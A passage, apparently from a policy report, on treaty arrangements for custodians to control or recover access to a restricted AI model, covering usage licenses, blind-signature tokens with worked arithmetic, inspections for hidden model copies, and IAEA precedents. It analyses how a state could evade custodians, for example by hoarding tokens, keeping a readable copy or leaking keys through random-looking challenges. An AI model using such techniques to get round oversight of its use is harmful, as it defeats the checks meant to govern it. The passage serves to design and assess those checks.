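To hide every surge, a fixed schedule has to cover the busiest day. In the invented log, the state would have to request 200 licenses every day, or 1,400 a week instead of 40. The custodians would then be permitting 35 times the normal amount of use, and a state with a forbidden purpose could use the surplus without anyone noticing. At one hour per request, each custodian would also need 35 full-time reviewers instead of one. The parties could settle on 20 licenses a day, which would hide ordinary busy days but not an emergency.

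Unused licenses would have to expire at the end of the day so that the state couldn't save them up. The schedule would also have to continue during holidays and breakdowns, or the first missed request would reveal that something had happened.

Batching would reduce the number of requests. The state could send one request every Friday for the following week's jobs, and the custodians would know the weekly total but not the day or hour of each job. But if a crisis began on Monday, the state would have to wait until Friday or send an urgent request, which would stand out.

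Relays remove some details before passing a request on. One version of the *C8s* key-release design puts a proxy between the protected programs and an outside key vault. The proxy checks each program's attestation, and the vault communicates only with the proxy. A custodian could use this design but would have to trust the proxy's checks instead of making its own.

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes a similar division of labor for anonymous tokens on the internet. One organization checks that a user or device qualifies, and another issues the token without needing to know whose it is. The protection can fail if the two organizations share what they know.

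Anonymity also depends on having enough users. Davidson and colleagues contrast a group of two possible users with one of 2³² (about four billion). A treaty might cover only a few operators. If five states shared a relay and the news reported a blackout in one of them, the custodians could easily guess where a surge of requests came from. With only one operator, a relay can hide which data center sent a request, but not which state.

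**Local checks** keep the details on the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their sealed chips could compare each use with an agreed rule and report only that all use up to a certain date had complied. A chip could also time a signal to a trusted landmark, without identifying itself, and then attest only that it was inside the permitted area.

This requires a rule precise enough for a computer to apply, such as "analyze only the programs on this list" rather than "do not help prepare an attack." For cases a chip can't decide, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector study the detailed records in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember.

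A state could also keep the full log sealed at home and agree to open it only after a serious incident. Petrie proposes that the security blocks in his off-switch design could produce a tamper-resistant log of what each chip had done. Custodians who relied on such a log would learn very little until an incident occurred, but they could not refuse a particular use before it happened.

### Approving a request without seeing it

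Blind signatures let a custodian approve a message without seeing its contents. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced them for untraceable digital payments. A physical equivalent is to put a document in an envelope lined with carbon paper and have someone sign the outside. The signature transfers to the document, but the signer never sees the text.

*RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies a version of blind signatures based on the widely used RSA signature system. In a small example, the custodian publishes two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 7, secret. To sign a message, it raises the message to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and taking the remainder again, which should give the message back.

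The operator wants a signature on the message 5. It chooses a random blinding factor, 2, and hides the message:

5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33

The custodian receives the 7 and signs it:

7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28

It returns the 28. The operator removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2, which gives 14. (When a number doesn't divide evenly, the operator multiplies by the blinding factor's inverse instead. Here the inverse is 17, and 28 × 17 = 476 also leaves 14.)

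The 14 is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the modulus. The custodian would have produced the same 14 if it had signed the 5 directly.

The blinding factor cancels because raising 2³ to the power 7 gives 2²¹, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The custodian has therefore returned the real signature multiplied by 2, and only the operator knows to divide the result by 2.

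The custodian can't work out the message from the 7. If the message had been 10 and the blinding factor 16, the custodian would also have received 7. Each of the 20 possible messages that share no factor with 33 gives 7 with exactly one blinding factor, and the operator picked the blinding factor at random.

In a real system, the message could be a long random serial number. The program in the enclave would check the signature, run one job and reject that serial number if it were submitted again. The signed number would then be an anonymous, single-use token. To preserve the 3-of-5 rule, the enclave could require signatures from three custodians.

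### Limiting quantity without judging purpose

A custodian that signs 40 tokens a week can limit the state to 40 jobs a week. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption about RSA, someone who has obtained n signatures can't produce n + 1 signed messages.

The small example lacks this protection. The signature on 5 is 14 and the signature on 2 is 29. Multiplying them gives 406, which leaves 10 when divided by 33, and 10 is a valid signature on the message 10. The operator now has three approvals, although the custodian gave only two. Real systems prevent this by hashing and encoding each message before signing it, and by using numbers hundreds of digits long.

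The custodian can limit how much the model is used, but it can't refuse a particular job, such as one aimed at a foreign power grid. All it receives is a number like 7, which doesn't show what it is approving. It can stop signing altogether, but that would also block the state's ordinary work.

The parties could reduce this problem by giving up a little privacy. For example, custodians could use one signing key for jobs that examine only the listed grid software and another for everything else, and the program in the enclave would enforce the difference. The custodians would then know how many tokens of each type the state had requested, and they could refuse requests for the second type. Davidson and colleagues warn that each extra piece of information attached to a token makes its user easier to single out, so the number of types should stay small.

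A zero-knowledge proof could go further by showing that a hidden message follows a rule without disclosing anything else about it. Denis and colleagues mention this possibility but don't specify how to do it. The operator might prove that its hidden request names an approved program, but no such proof can establish what officials plan to do with the answer.

Blind signatures don't hide when the state asked for tokens or how many it got. If the state can store tokens, it can hide when it uses them by collecting them on the first of the month and spending them when it likes. But Davidson and colleagues point out that clients could hoard tokens and pool them. A state that received 40 a week could save 2,080 over a year and spend them all in two days. Custodians can prevent this by changing their signing key every month and having the enclave reject tokens signed with an old one.

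Tokens also don't replace key release. If the enclave needs fresh key shares every time it loads the model, the custodians see those requests however the state uses its tokens. Blind signatures are therefore more useful for approving tasks or queries once the model is loaded. They also suit a treaty that mainly limits the amount of use, such as one that allows a model for research but forbids running it on an industrial scale.

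### Data that has to leave the site

An operator may also worry that the messages leaving its data center could secretly carry data out. Petrie estimates that in his off-switch design, about 10 kilobytes of challenges must leave the chip before an authority can issue licenses, and notes that this may raise fears of data theft. The concern is greatest for air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks.

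Each challenge is a 128-bit (16-byte) random number, so 10 kilobytes can hold the challenges for about 600 security blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks, the largest number in Petrie's calculations, would have to send 160 kilobytes.

Ten kilobytes a day from each chip is far too little to steal a large model quickly. Even if all 325 chips in the invented log sent that much and every byte carried stolen weights, sending out two terabytes would take about 1,700 years. But the 32-byte data key would fit in two challenges, and ten kilobytes could hold about five pages of text, enough to list the unfixed flaws in a power grid.

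Guards can't find such a leak by reading the challenges, because encrypted data looks like random numbers. The state would have to trust that the chip's designer hadn't hidden its secrets in them. The custodians have a related worry about key release, because the enclave's reply to their challenge includes a temporary public key that also looks random, and a dishonest program could choose that key to pass the data key to the operator. Both sides therefore need to audit the part of the system that generates random numbers.

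Blind signatures have the same weakness. Denis and colleagues warn that a malicious program could hide information, such as a user's internet address, in supposedly random values. But if the randomness were removed, a dishonest custodian could publish a specially constructed public key and use it to learn about messages that are easy to guess, such as "version 4, grid check". The recommended versions prevent this by adding 32 random bytes to each message.

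For chip licenses, the parties can avoid random challenges by using Petrie's variant with a block number and a counter, which lets the state check each value before it leaves. If the challenges must be random, a courier could take them out on a storage device after guards check that the file is exactly the agreed length. This would limit the size of a leak but not rule one out.

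## What each arrangement requires a state to open to outsiders

A state that lets foreign experts audit how its machines generate random numbers has already opened part of its data center to them. How much more it has to open depends on whether the custodians hold keys only for recovery or authorize each use of a model. The entries in this table are inferences from the designs described so far, because no treaty has used either arrangement.

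| | Recovery-only custody | Per-use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | One device that generates and splits the key | An enclave the custodians trust at every site, and a permanent link to the custodians |
| Access at setup | Custodians witness one key ceremony | Custodians inspect the machines, review the serving software and look for readable copies |
| Access in ordinary operation | Custodians test their shares every year and may rehearse a recovery when the model changes | Custodians approve every software update, inspect the machines again and keep looking for copies |
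| Access after an incident | Custodians confirm that the key is lost and check the machine that will receive it | Inspectors examine the logs, the machines and any site that might hold a copy |

A license needs almost everything in the right-hand column, except that the link to the custodians only has to work when the operator renews.

The key ceremony can take place outside the data center, in a neutral building where the parties could watch a new hardware module generate the wrapping key and split it into five shares. The operator would take the working copy of the key back to the data center in a second, sealed module. The witnesses would never see the operator's machines or the program that runs the model. A rehearsal is more intrusive if it compares the deposited model with the one in daily use, but the state could refuse that comparison. A faulty backup mainly hurts the state, so custodians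 have little reason to insist on the comparison unless the treaty also relies on the backup for investigations.

Per-use custodians have to check the serving software more carefully than recovery-only custodians do, and they have to check it again whenever it changes. If the operator updates it 50 times a year and each review takes 40 hours, each custodian needs about one full-time reviewer, which is affordable. The delay could be a bigger problem. If someone finds a security flaw, the operator will want to install the fix that day, but the fixed program has a new hash that the custodians haven't approved. Until they approve it, the state has to run software with a known flaw or stop using the model.

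The custodians may also want to know where the chips came from. For their sealed AI chips, Aarne and Petrie propose security cameras in the factories, resident staff from each major bloc, background checks on workers and tamper-evident packaging for shipments. The factory's equipment might also require an international representative's authorization before making a different design. These measures would move much of the inspection from the operator's country to the manufacturer's. A state that makes its own chips would have to accept inspectors both where it makes them and where it uses them.

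### A veto and the hidden copy

Per-use authorization is more intrusive because it needs inspections to check that the operator has not kept a spare readable copy of the model. A spare copy does not undermine recovery-only custody, and it makes the operator less likely to need the custodians. Under per-use authorization, however, it lets the operator run the model even after the custodians refuse. The states most likely to want a forbidden use are probably also the most likely to keep a copy. If four out of five of them did, a veto without inspections would stop only one in five, while every honest state would still have to send requests and wait for answers.

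A hidden copy of a model is hard to find because its two terabytes fit on one ordinary-looking disk. Inspectors could instead look for the computers needed to run it, but there may not be many. Running it on twenty-five H100s, at about 700 watts each, would use roughly 420 kilowatt-hours a day. That is less than an eighth of the roughly 3,600 a day that Ansari reports for training BLOOM, a language model from 2022. Ansari also reports that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chips and data centers, but expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape it.

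Inspectors would have to ask for access to places with no declared connection to the model, such as military computer rooms. Even a thorough search could make a hidden copy less likely but could not rule one out.

Custodians need less access if the veto isn't meant to restrain the government itself. A government might want foreign approval as a safeguard against a rogue general or a thief inside its own data center. It would then have its own reasons to destroy readable copies, and the custodians could more easily trust its claim that it had done so.

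### Plutonium that a state could ask to have back

Governments have argued before about how much control outsiders should have over a dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own uranium mines and the plants that make fissile material, and would inspect and license nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it considered the inspections a threat to its sovereignty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997).

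The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, received a narrower power. Article XII.A.5 of its statute covers plutonium and other fissile material that a state recovers from used reactor fuel. To prevent stockpiling, the agency may require the state to deposit with it whatever exceeds the state's needs for specified peaceful uses. The agency must return the material promptly when the state asks, for use under the same conditions. The article applies only to projects the agency supports and to arrangements in which the parties have asked for its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for military use. The Nautilus Institute reported that, by 1997, the agency had never exercised its rights of custody.

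It had considered doing so. A study summarized in the IAEA Bulletin tentatively concluded that it might be time to activate the article, and in December 1978 the agency's head convened an expert group on international plutonium storage. According to the Nautilus Institute, the group started from the assumption that all separated plutonium beyond a state's current needs would be stored internationally. The group had trouble deciding how to define "excess", where to put the stores and when to release the plutonium.

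Its final report considered several sets of release conditions. Under the most comprehensive system, the agency would keep control of all plutonium. A state that wanted some would have to submit a "statement of use" showing a legitimate peaceful purpose, which the agency could assess before releasing anything. Under a voluntary system, states would register their excess stocks and get them back immediately on request. The main dispute was whether the agency could withhold a state's own plutonium if the stated purpose didn't satisfy the agency.

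A statement of use is much like an authorization request for a model.

The group worked on one plan for three years. In early 1982, some developing countries proposed a less restrictive plan, and three other countries responded with a stricter one (de Montmollin, 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The group sent all three plans to the agency's board without recommending any.

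None of them took effect. An expert review published by the IAEA (2005) concludes that these and several similar initiatives failed mainly because the parties couldn't agree on the commitments and conditions for taking part. Countries that wanted to reuse plutonium were particularly worried that suppliers might interrupt their fuel supply. The initiatives then lost much of their momentum as the growth of nuclear power slowed. Because the review explains these failures together, it doesn't show how much the dispute over release mattered on its own.

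The main countries producing and using plutonium failed to agree on custody, but Fischer writes in a history of the agency that they later agreed to publish reports on their stocks, production and use. Governments might likewise be more willing to report on a restricted model than to ask permission to run it, although a single case is weak evidence for this.

### A fuel reserve that leaves trade alone

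The agency has had more success with a reserve for emergencies. Since October 2019 it has operated a bank of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power reactors but is not enriched enough for a bomb. The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, which could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The IAEA owns the uranium, and local authorities are responsible for its security. States continue to buy their fuel from ordinary suppliers, and the bank must not distort that market.

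A state can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a power plant and the state can't obtain fuel any other way. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared nuclear material in its latest report on the state, and its board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. The agency's director general decides whether the request meets these criteria, which the board approved in advance. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel.

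The bank resembles recovery-only custody because states don't need its approval for everyday use. If the agency stopped responding, their reactors would keep running on fuel from their usual suppliers. A treaty on AI models could also use criteria agreed in advance, as the bank does, so that custodians wouldn't have to invent a test during an emergency.

The bank seems undemanding partly because its customers have already let inspectors in. Before a state can buy from the bank, it must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its civil program. The bank has reason to require this because it supplies material the state doesn't have. A backup custodian only restores access to a model the state was already running, so it shouldn't need such broad inspections. The bank's success also doesn't show that states would accept similar rules for plutonium,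 which is far more sensitive than low-enriched uranium.

### What copying changes

Nobody can copy uranium or plutonium. A state that deposits 100 kilograms of plutonium has 100 kilograms less at home, and inspectors can measure what remains. If 8 kilograms disappear, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as significant for making a weapon, the accounts should show a gap. But a state that hands over an encrypted model may still have a readable one, and copying the weights leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find.

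The statute gives inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material. The same right would achieve less for a model because it has no fixed quantity to account for.

Reactor fuel also runs out, unlike readable weights, so a supplier that regrets one delivery can refuse the next, and the reactor will eventually stop.

A state that breaks a seal on nuclear material still has to turn the material into a weapon, which may give others time to respond, but a state could use a model's weights the same day it extracts them. This difference weakens Ansari's argument that the right standard for AI treaties is tamper-evident assurance, like the agency's nuclear safeguards, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

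### Open designs and narrow reviews

The statute lets the agency object to a reactor's design only if the design would further a military purpose, fail to meet health and safety standards or not allow effective safeguards. A treaty could limit software reviews in a similar way, so that custodians could reject an update for exposing the weights but not for making a rival's model faster. The reviewers would still have read the code and could pass on what they learned.

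Open designs would let experts do much of this work without visiting the operator. Aarne and Petrie point to the open security hardware designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, and the open-source operating-system kernel seL4. An operator might publish the small program that receives the key and controls everything leaving the enclave, while keeping its faster serving code private. The custodians would then rely on the published program to contain the private one.

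A published design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think rivals could make it harder to hide a weakness by designing the system together and justifying each choice. Tamper-resistant enclosures would still be difficult, because proving them secure is harder than checking software or a chip's logic.

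Rivals could also avoid relying on a single design. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, which would have to produce identical outputs. A backdoor in one processor wouldn't work unless the other had it too. Aarne and Petrie give an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 percent as an example of what would be tolerable. But the device would lock whenever the outputs differed, so either bloc could presumably shut down the model by making its processor produce a different output.

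Even a perfect design doesn't show that the chips in the data center match it. Someone still has to examine the chips.

### Inspecting a sample

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If there are n compromised devices and inspectors test each device with probability p, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 devices are compromised, sampling at a rate of 0.001 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is less effective at protecting custody of a single model because an attacker needs to compromise far fewer devices.

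| Compromised devices | Chance of testing at least one at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 25 | 2.5 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 95 percent |

It takes 25 H100s to hold the two-terabyte model. If breaking into one device is enough to extract the weights, the last row applies, and inspectors would have to test nearly every device. These figures also assume that a test always recognizes a compromised device.

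Sampling could also reduce visits. If the state had ten declared sites, inspectors might visit one at random each month instead of being stationed at all ten. The state would have to be ready for a visit at any declared site but would host foreign inspectors at only one at a time. Tampering at the other nine could go unnoticed for months, and sampling would not cover sites the inspectors didn't know about.

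### Proofs that disclose only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof could make some inspections unnecessary. Suppose the custodians want to know whether the state's key service still has the wrapping key they have backed up. In the earlier example, that key was 7, and the dealer published 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. The operator can use a method devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr to prove that it knows the key without disclosing it.

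The operator picks a random number, 4, and sends the custodian 2⁴, which is 16. The custodian replies with a random challenge, 3. The operator multiplies the challenge by the key and adds its random number:

4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3 when divided by 11

It sends back 3. The custodian computes 2³ = 8 and compares it with 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The two match because 16 is 2⁴ and 13 is the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, so both sides equal 2 raised to 4 + 3 × 7, modulo 23.

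An operator that had lost the key could prepare an answer to only one of the eleven possible challenges, and real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess has almost no chance of working. The custodian can't work out the key from the answer because it doesn't know the random number the operator chose, 4.

Under recovery-only custody, a proof like this could replace a visit to the key service. It would show that the operator had the right key at that moment, but not that the operator used it for the current model.

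Per-use custodians would want proofs of more complicated statements, such as that every program run on the declared machines was on the approved list. The state could then keep the details of its jobs private, but the custodians would still learn the rule, the result and when the proof arrived. Ansari counts privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that treaty proposals depend on but that aren't yet good enough for governance. Even a working version would cover only the machines that took part, so a state could pass every test while keeping a readable copy of the model on an undeclared computer.
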